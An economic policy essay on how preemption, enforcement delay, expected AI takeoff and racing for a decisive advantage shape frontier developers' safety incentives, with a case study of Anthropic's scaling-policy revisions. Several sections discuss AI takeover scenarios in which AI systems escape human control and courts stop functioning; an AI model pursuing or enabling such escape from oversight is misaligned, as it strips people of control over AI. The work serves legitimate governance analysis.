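Three laws that might each fail can influence a firm more than one law that will probably survive. Suppose a firm can prepare now for $100 million, or wait and spend $120 million only if a law survives. If a single state has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its law, the expected cost of waiting is $96 million, so the firm waits. If three states each have an independent 50 per cent chance, and the same safeguards would satisfy all three laws, the chance that at least one law stands is 87.5 per cent. The expected cost of waiting is then $105 million, so the firm prepares now.

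Federal preemption undermines this by making the laws fail together. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Congress overrides all three, the chance that any of them stands falls to about 61 per cent, and the firm waits again. A serious attempt at preemption can therefore weaken several state laws even if it never succeeds.

The result also changes if the states' requirements differ. Suppose $60 million of the preparation would satisfy every state and another $40 million would be useful in only one. The firm should do the shared part now, since an 87.5 per cent chance of needing it is enough to justify it, and leave the rest until it knows whether that state's law will stand. A developer facing many uncertain regulators would tend to prepare for the requirements their rules share. For frontier AI, these are currently safety frameworks and incident reports, which California, New York and Illinois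 all require.

Trump's order argues that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The objection is fair where state rules differ only in forms and definitions, because companies then spend more on lawyers without making anything safer. It is weaker for frontier safety laws, because these apply to few companies, which can afford to comply with several versions of a similar rule.

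One regulator that would certainly act gives firms more reason to prepare than three that might, provided its rules are as strict. They may be weaker, because a company that wants a weaker rule has to win only once in Congress but many times in the states. A single election can also lead to the repeal of a single regulator's rules, as happened with Biden's executive order on AI.

The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this weakness by letting several enforcers apply one set of federal rules. The US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opted in could seek its ordinary penalties. If the federal official and three states each had an independent 30 per cent chance of acting on a violation, the chance that at least one would act would be 76 per cent. Only the Commerce Secretary could order emergency suspensions, so a developer could largely discount them under a sympathetic president,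 but that president could not order the states to stop seeking fines.

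## A test case: Anthropic's scaling policy and the regulation it was waiting for

Anthropic's safety policy is a test case for whether developers make fewer expensive safety promises when they expect weaker or later rules. The company promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 and named an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons.

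The chemical companies behind Responsible Care wanted, at least in part, to avoid new laws, whereas Anthropic hoped its restraint would help bring about laws that would bind its rivals too.

### The promise and the hopes behind it

Anthropic built its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments, as it explains in a post about the policy's 2026 rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

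The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. According to Williams and Freund, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, still included this commitment.

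Anthropic hoped the policy would help in four ways:

- Its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of training and launching a model, and so develop them faster.
- Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws.
- When a model reached a dangerous capability, the evidence would help to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- By the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone, governments would see the danger and help.

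In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes one way that good practice can spread between companies (Amodei, 2026). He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Rivals copy the practice because they are losing recruits, so regulation plays no part.

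The last of the four hopes did depend on governments. Anthropic could afford the early safeguards by itself, but it expected to need help with the later ones. Suppose a six-month pause would cost a developer $1 billion if a law made its rivals pause too, and $10 billion if they carried on. Suppose also that the developer values the added safety at $4 billion. If r is the chance that such a law will exist when the pause falls due, the developer should be willing to promise a pause when

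r × 1 + (1 − r) × 10 < 4

This requires r to be above two-thirds. The expected cost of the promise is $2.8 billion when r is 80 per cent and $6.4 billion when r is 40 per cent. The developer could withdraw the promise because its forecast of the law had changed, even if it valued safety as much as before.

### What worked and what did not

Anthropic counts the stronger safeguards as a success. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, it built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy, and lawmakers later drew on these policies.

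This is the company's assessment of itself, but the timing of the ASL-3 safeguards is informative. Anthropic activated them four months after President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, when no federal law seemed likely. The worsening prospects for regulation did not stop it from keeping a promise it could reasonably keep on its own.

The capability thresholds worked less well, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

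The same thing happened with the threshold for AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. In these uncertain cases the company took the precaution anyway, but it could not expect other companies or governments to do the same on evidence that had left its own experts unsure.

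Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. It wrote in February 2026 that policymakers now put competitiveness and economic growth first, and that safety had so far gained little support at the federal level. Meanwhile, its models were approaching the levels at which it had expected to need government help. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard, SL5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and thinks companies will probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

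Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet. The company says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. The new version has separate lists of what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

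The lists differ most for AI that could automate or greatly speed up research. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a system should make a strong argument that nobody, not even a team backed by a powerful state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results. It expects to lead the industry but doesn't guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

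The company also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Goals like this can lead to real work, but a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to reach. Anthropic had said in advance that it was moderately confident of reaching this one.

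Anthropic must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the report justifies going ahead partly on the ground that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, it must explain what the company did to encourage regulation. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. This rule forces Anthropic to state the argument openly, though no outsider has the power to reject it.

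### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 does contain promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which the February text defined as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The last column gives a rough judgment of whether each promise applied in December 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it apply? |
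|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead | Probably not, because rivals are close |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good | Probably not, because such evidence about every rival would be hard to get |
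| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Possibly, for particular safeguards |

Anthropic promises to delay if it is far ahead or if all its serious rivals are careful. It makes no such promise for a close race in which at least one rival is careless. A voluntary pause would set Anthropic back most in that situation, which is also the one it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

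Other developers had already made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says, more vaguely, that the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

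OpenAI and Anthropic treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can confirm that a rival lacks them. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that its rivals are far behind or strong evidence that they are careful, so it may go ahead if it isn't sure. Developers usually know little about each other's unreleased models and security, so OpenAI's clause is more demanding on paper, although OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions.

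If every developer adopted such clauses, they could all end up careful or all careless, much as the five developers in the earlier example might run enough safety programmes or none. A law binding all of them would settle which outcome they reach, as would outside inspections that let each company see what the others are doing.

### The threshold that Anthropic then reached

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April, after readers of version 3.0 asked for clearer wording, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it gave the trustees power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in May it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

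Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the threshold for automated AI research in more detail. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

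Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and use it three times as efficiently, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled when a single year brings that much. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

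On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company bases its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

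Version 3.4 uses the same threshold to define a highly capable model, so Anthropic may well have met the first half of the condition for delaying, which is having such a model. The second half, being in the lead, is not met if competitors are close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 2023 promise would have required Anthropic to pause if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards, but the current policy allows it to continue.

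### A delay that no rule required

Anthropic slowed down anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and safety work by then. It also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay, which had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

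A six-week delay would take away half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that the essay announced more than a delay, because Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safer.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to The Straits Times, Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. His essay lists such a speed limit among five principles for legislation and presents the company's own actions as first steps towards following them. Acting alone, Anthropic accepts about a sixth to a quarter of the wait its chief executive recommended, which gives a rough idea of how much expected regulation of rivals could matter.

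The comparison has limits, because recommending 90 days doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, and the company might object to details of an actual law. Anthropic also says it may lengthen the wait over time. Still, companies rarely name both the restraint they think is needed and the restraint they will accept alone.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

The promise may have lapsed because Anthropic no longer expected the regulation that the promise depended on. This fits the company's original hope that governments would help with the later safeguards, and its complaint in 2026 that they had not. By February 2026, Anthropic had got much of the transparency regulation it wanted, in California and the EU, but it no longer expected that a rule would soon make its rivals adopt equally strong safeguards, or pause if they couldn't.

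A sceptic could say that Anthropic made the change because of competition and used politics as an excuse. Version 3.0 partly supports this. Its introduction attributes the change to a "collective action problem" among developers, while the complaint about the political climate appears in the accompanying post. The timing also fits, since Anthropic kept the promise through more than a year of political setbacks and withdrew it two weeks after saying that it could barely rule out a further threshold.

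The two explanations overlap. Pausing puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage only if its rivals aren't required to pause too. In the earlier example, a developer might keep its promise for years with only a 40 per cent chance of a law, because it seemed unlikely to have to pause, then withdraw the promise when a pause seemed close. Neither competition nor the poor prospects for regulation would have been enough alone to cause the withdrawal.

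If Congress passed a strict law that bound every developer, a company that had been waiting for such a law should support it and accept a duty to pause, while a company that had used politics as an excuse should find new objections. Anthropic's support for candidates who favour stronger safeguards and Amodei's proposals for legislation count somewhat in its favour, but they involve much less sacrifice than a pause would.

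Even a strict American law might not bring the promise back. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Congress cannot bind Chinese developers. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Anthropic's willingness to stop depends on whether it believes AI can be built safely, outsiders need to know what evidence would change that belief.

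The promise may also never have bound Anthropic. No court could enforce it, and the company could rewrite it with its board's approval. Anthropic had changed inconvenient details before. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Since October 2024, a footnote in the policy had also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections.

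That footnote means the promise already depended on what rivals did sixteen months before version 3.0. But a promise can affect conduct without being enforceable. Anthropic's staff built the classifiers because the policy required them, and the company has kept its ASL-3 protections under the new version. Anthropic seems to have kept the promise when the burden was manageable, but not when doing so might have made it fall behind its rivals.

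### How far one case goes

Anthropic's conduct contradicts the strong claim that firms hold back only when they expect a law to bind their rivals. The company activated ASL-3 in 2025 and delayed pretraining in 2026 with no such law in place. The case better fits a weaker claim, that a firm will take some steps alone but will not commit in advance to a very large sacrifice unless it expects rivals to face the same duty.

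If Anthropic had been bound to pause, rivals could have planned around the pause, and legislators could have cited it as a standard that one company already accepted. A delay that Anthropic chose and can end when it likes gives them less to rely on, but it lets the company respond to dangers it did not foresee when it wrote the policy.

The November delay doesn't settle what role expected regulation played, because several things had changed since February and any of them could have led to it. The White House was still asking companies to "police yourselves", as Basu (2026) summed up its September pact in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, but voters had just elected a Congress more likely to pass a strict law. Anthropic had also become a listed company with more to lose from a lawsuit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had found that Anthropic's models were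 improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. And in September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needed time to catch up.

The 14-day wait offers a better test. If OpenAI and Google adopted the same wait, or Congress required one, and Anthropic then lengthened its own towards 60 days, that would be good evidence that competition had kept its wait short. If Anthropic stayed at 14 days, competition would look like less of an obstacle than the company says it is.

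## How an expected takeoff shrinks a future penalty

Timing, like competition, can lead a developer to take less care than it thinks the whole industry should. A developer that expects a fast takeoff may doubt that any court or agency will still be able to punish it by the time a new rule is ready.

Uncertainty and delay already reduce what a future penalty is worth to a firm. An expected takeoff can reduce it much further.

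### What a penalty is worth today

Suppose a developer faces a penalty L, which it will have to pay with chance p after T years. If it discounts future money at a yearly rate r, the penalty is worth this much to it today:

p × L × e<sup>−rT</sup>

A $10 billion penalty with a 50 per cent chance of being imposed in three years, discounted at 10 per cent a year, has an expected present cost of $3.7 billion. The 50 per cent chance reduces the $10 billion to $5 billion, and the delay takes off another $1.3 billion. The developer should be willing to spend up to $3.7 billion today on a precaution certain to spare it the penalty.

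Including a takeoff requires two more numbers. The first, h, is the yearly rate at which the developer expects a takeoff to arrive, so the chance of having none within T years is e<sup>−hT</sup>. The second, s, is the chance that enforcement still works after a takeoff. The penalty is then worth

p × L × e<sup>−rT</sup> × [e<sup>−hT</sup> + s(1 − e<sup>−hT</sup>)]

The first term in the square brackets covers the case where the penalty comes before any takeoff and enforcement works as usual. The second covers the case where the takeoff comes first. The formula is a simple illustration, not an established model of AI regulation, though lenders use the same form of calculation to value a loan that may default.

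| h | s | Chance of a takeoff within three years | Value of the penalty today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0% | $3.7bn |
| 0.3 | 0 | 59% | $1.5bn |
| 1 | 0 | 95% | $0.18bn |
| 1 | 0.5 | 95% | $1.9bn |

In the second row, the developer thinks a takeoff will probably come first and that nobody could punish it afterwards, so the expected penalty falls by more than half. In the third row, the developer is almost sure of this. A $200 million safety programme that was clearly worth the money in the first row no longer pays for itself, although the law has not changed.

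The last row has the same expected takeoff as the row above, but the developer thinks enforcement has an even chance of surviving it. This makes the penalty worth about ten times as much. Once a developer is nearly certain of an early takeoff, the penalty's value depends almost entirely on s.

When s is zero, h has the same effect as a higher discount rate. A developer with h at 0.3 in effect discounts future penalties at 40 per cent a year instead of 10. The Californian water users who ignored distant limits on pumping may have had similarly high discount rates, though for more ordinary reasons than an expected takeoff.

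The formula assumes that the chance of a takeoff is the same every year. A developer that thinks this chance is rising can replace e<sup>−hT</sup> with its own estimate of the chance that no takeoff happens by the due date. The formula also leaves out what the developer might gain by winning the race to powerful AI, which could outweigh even a penalty it was sure to pay.

### How long enforcement takes

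For a rule that doesn't exist yet, T includes the time it takes for lawmakers to pass the rule, for the rule to take effect, and for officials to find a violation and win their case. The table covers only the time until a rule is final or binding, except in the row on the EU's enforcement powers. The last column gives the share of a penalty's value that would remain for a developer looking ahead from the start of each period, if officials could collect on its final day. It assumes that h is 0.3, s is zero and the discount rate is 10 per cent.

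| Rule | Measured from | Measured to | Months | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Main requirements announced, July 2025 | Duties begin, January 2026 | 6 | 82% |
| Average US federal regulation | Proposal | Final rule | 21 | 50% |
| California's frontier rules, counting the vetoed bill | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | SB 53's duties begin, January 2026 | 23 | 46% |
| Colorado's AI law | First version signed, May 2024 | Replacement due to begin, January 2027 | 31 | 36% |
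| EU duties for general-purpose models | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | Duties begin, August 2025 | 51 | 18% |
| The same duties | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | Enforcement powers begin, August 2026 | 63 | 12% |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | Duties due to begin, December 2027 | 79 | 7% |

SB 53 looks fast partly because California's legislators had already argued over SB 1047. The EU figures for general-purpose models probably overstate the lag, since lawmakers added specific duties for them only after the Commission's original proposal. Even so, a developer in 2021 that expected a takeoff at this rate would have had little financial reason to prepare for the Act.

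These lags don't include the time needed to punish anyone. If an investigation and trial took two years, a penalty under SB 53 would arrive two and a half years after the announcement instead of six months, and the share left would fall from 82 to 37 per cent. For a law already in force, the only lag that matters is the time taken by the investigation and trial.

### How soon a takeoff might come

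Nobody can observe h directly. The most relevant measurement is how much AI already speeds up AI research, since that process would drive a takeoff.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, until late October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

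*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this reasoning.

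Even a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which is far short of a takeoff, makes regulation's lag more serious. If a rule takes three years to arrive, AI advances as much in that time as it used to in six. Lawmakers are then more likely to write the rule for systems that developers no longer use, which lowers p even if no takeoff occurs.

The doubling may also understate how much AI is helping. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If the two normally contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these matter equally,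 so improving methods three times as fast with no extra computing power takes nine times as much work.

Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and estimates a roughly tenfold speed-up of researchers. She stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Better models could speed up researchers further, and the researchers would then build better models faster. She finds that a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. A developer that saw even odds of superintelligence within a year would have an h of about 0.7. If enforcement would not survive the takeoff, a 50 per cent chance of a $10 billion penalty in three years would have an expected present cost to that developer of less than $0.5 billion.

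Anthropic has not published a probability or a date for a takeoff, but its November announcement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research is some evidence of what it expects. As Zinner explains, meeting the threshold requires both that the pace of progress has doubled and that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic therefore appears to expect progress to keep speeding up, even if it is unsure when or by how much.

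Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Toronto in November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

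A one-in-three chance within a year corresponds to h of about 0.4. If the rate stayed the same, the chance within three years would be 70 per cent, and the $10 billion penalty would be worth $1.1 billion if s were zero. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) separately puts the chance of takeover within three years near 50 per cent if AI companies take no proactive steps. No court could punish a developer after a takeover, so on that figure alone a penalty due in three years loses about half its value.

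In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions can keep it under human control. A developer that put the chance of a takeoff at 10 per cent over the next ten years would set h at about 0.01. The penalty would still be worth $3.6 billion, almost as much as if a takeoff were impossible.

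METR's assessment, which appeared 19 months after their essay, makes a very low h harder to defend but doesn't refute the essay. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI could get better at these very quickly while hospitals, courts and government offices change slowly. Their claim about institutions is also partly a claim about s. A developer could expect a takeoff almost at once (h at 1) and still value the penalty at $3.5 billion, provided it thought enforcement was 95 per cent likely to survive.

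### Why enforcement might fail after a takeoff

Enforcement could fail because an AI takeover has left no working courts. Wells quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens and even the US president is as unable to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. Nobody could then collect a fine from the developer, and its owners might not be alive. Larger penalties or better-funded regulators would not help in this case.

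Christiano's figures also suggest an upper limit on s. He told Patel that the risk of takeover within a year was significantly more than 10 per cent if developers moved at full speed. Under roughly the same condition, he put the chance of superintelligence at one in three. Takeover would therefore follow superintelligence in more than three out of ten cases, so s could be no higher than about 0.7.

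The agency that brings cases to court might also fall behind, even if the courts survive. It may not understand the new systems, or its rules may use an outdated definition of dangerous AI. The developer itself may be unable to explain what happened. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing, in a passage quoted by Zinner, that as AI speeds up its work the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" in ways that people may find difficult to understand and control. An investigator who arrived two years later would be unlikely to learn more than the company knew at the time.

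Governments can help an overtaken agency catch up by hiring experts, using AI to examine records, and requiring developers to log important decisions in a form that outsiders can check. The records that Anthropic already plans to keep might also help a court, if they last.

In other cases, officials might be able to punish the developer but choose not to. If the army, the power grid and much of the economy relied on one company's models, a government might hesitate to suspend them or to impose a fine that could bankrupt the company. Punishment would be more likely if there were several suppliers, if penalties could hurt the company's owners without interrupting its service, or if the enforcers depended on the company less, as state attorneys general do.

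A developer could estimate s by weighing these cases. The figures below are invented, but they produce the value of 0.5 used earlier.

| Situation after a takeoff | Chance | Enforcement compared with normal | Contribution to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working courts | 20% | None | 0 |
| Agency overtaken | 30% | One-third as likely to succeed | 0.1 |
| Developer too important to punish | 20% | Half as likely | 0.1 |
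| Little has changed | 30% | As before | 0.3 |

If the government made sure its agency could keep up, s would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. With h at 1, the $10 billion penalty would then be worth $2.6 billion today instead of $1.9 billion. Preparing an agency for a takeoff can therefore make developers more careful now, as long as they notice the preparations and expect them to work.

A takeoff could also make punishment more likely. Frightening events might persuade a legislature that had ignored AI safety for years to act within days, and a developer that expected this would set s above 1. But legislators would need to see the takeoff happening, and Congress could probably miss it, since a developer can. Anthropic says in its filing, as Zinner quotes it, that it may not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred", and in a later version it admits that this has happened before.

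### Why the developer's belief matters

Every number in the formula is the developer's own estimate. Suppose two developers face the same $10 billion penalty, with the same chance and delay, and each could avoid it with a $1 billion precaution. One estimates h at 0.03, so it values the penalty at $3.4 billion and takes the precaution. The other estimates h at 1 and s at zero, so it values the penalty at $0.18 billion and doesn't take the precaution.

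If no takeoff comes, the second developer may well have to pay $10 billion three years later. The law would then have been enforced as written but would not have prevented the harm. If a takeoff does come, the first developer will have spent $1 billion to avoid a penalty that nobody could have imposed, but the public will still have benefited from its precautions.

People who run frontier AI companies probably expect a takeoff more than most legislators do, because expecting one is a reason to found or join such a company. On Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). Anthropic may exaggerate in a prospectus because it is written for investors, but a company that plans its business around a rapid speed-up is unlikely to assume a very low h when it weighs a future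 fine.

These beliefs can also change much faster than the law. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano cited METR's finding and about a month of new mathematical results when explaining what had changed his view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's report led many people to expect a takeoff sooner. If a developer had raised its estimate of h from 0.1 to 0.4 that month, with s at zero, the penalty in the example would have fallen from $2.7 billion to $1.1 billion with no change in the law.

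Regulators may not notice such a change. According to Zinner, METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. Those forecasts are close to what a regulator would need to estimate h for Anthropic. Public tests are a poor substitute, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. A legislature could pass a penalty that looked severe without knowing that the developers had already discounted most of it.

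The formula includes only the financial effect of a penalty. A developer that expects a takeoff may be more careful for other reasons, such as fear of what its own models could do. Anthropic delayed its next round of pretraining in the same month it announced that it had met its threshold. But such care depends on the developer's own judgment, which regulation is supposed to back up.

### Shortening the wait

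Lawmakers can't do much about what developers believe, but they can change T. The table gives today's value of the same $10 billion penalty at a 50 per cent chance, with s set to zero throughout.

| Time until the penalty | No takeoff expected | h = 0.3 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.7bn | $1.5bn | $0.18bn |
| 1 year | $4.5bn | $3.4bn | $1.7bn |
| 6 months | $4.8bn | $4.1bn | $2.9bn |
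| 3 months | $4.9bn | $4.5bn | $3.8bn |

Cutting the wait from three years to one makes the penalty worth nine times as much to a developer with h at 1, but hardly matters to a developer that expects no takeoff. To get the same effect with a three-year wait, lawmakers would have to raise the penalty to about $90 billion, which many developers could not pay. A penalty that arrives within three months is worth slightly more to the developer with h at 1 than one that arrives after three years is to a developer that expects no takeoff.

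Faster enforcement would give officials less time to gather evidence, so they would lose more cases, which lowers p. But with h at 1, if officials won 50 per cent of cases in a three-year process, a one-year process would still deter more as long as they won more than about 6 per cent. A more serious objection is that faster enforcement could wrongly punish careful developers, because a developer that expects to be fined whatever it does has little reason to take care.

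The simplest way to shorten T is to have the law in force before it is needed. Daily fines also help because they start to add up soon after a violation. The FRONTIER Act would combine these with continuous outside access for the largest developers, so that an inspector might notice a violation within days.

However, quick enforcement can't make up for a trivial penalty. Even if California had a 50 per cent chance of collecting SB 53's $1 million maximum within three months, the penalty would be worth only about $380,000 today to a developer with h at 1. The $10 billion penalty due in three years would be worth nearly 500 times as much to the same developer, even though it believes a takeoff will almost certainly come first.

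Requiring developers to meet conditions before they train or release a model avoids the problem more completely. If a developer must first pass an outside inspection or pay a risk-based fee, T is zero and h drops out of the formula. The government needs to be able to stop the developer only at that point, when its courts and agencies still work. The difficulty, as with Trout's proposed fee, is judging the danger in advance.

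## Why a firm that expects a decisive advantage may ignore future rules

A penalty can fail to restrain a developer even if it arrives on time. The developer may expect to gain so much from being first that the penalty looks small, or it may expect winning to put it beyond the reach of courts and regulators. Faster enforcement would not solve either problem. The full argument has four premises:

1. A lead in AI can become a decisive advantage, so large that neither rivals nor governments can stop its holder.
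2. Safety work costs lead time.
3. A developer can't lose more than it is worth, but the prize has no such limit.
4. The winner can escape the rules or rewrite them.

Suppose the winner of the race would gain $1 trillion. A developer has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and a safety step would cut this to 27 per cent. The step would cost it an expected $30 billion (3 per cent of $1 trillion). If skipping the step brings a 50 per cent chance of a $3 billion fine, the expected penalty is only $1.5 billion, so the developer is better off skipping it.

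At the same 50 per cent chance, a fine above $60 billion would outweigh the $30 billion cost of the step, provided the developer could pay and officials could collect. But suppose a developer that loses the race is worth only $50 billion, and nobody can make the winner pay. The developer then pays at most $50 billion, and only if it loses the race (a 70 per cent chance) and officials win their case (50 per cent). However large the fine, its expected penalty can't exceed $17.5 billion, which is less than the cost of the step. If officials could also collect from the winner, a fine of about $85 billion would be enough, because a winner could pay it out of the prize.

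### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between AI developers for a decisive advantage. The model has no regulator, so it shows how much care developers would take out of self-interest.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is that team's "enmity" towards the others. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

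A developer that expects the winner to dominate everyone else has a high e. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, winning depends mostly on capability, so a developer gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, this has two effects:

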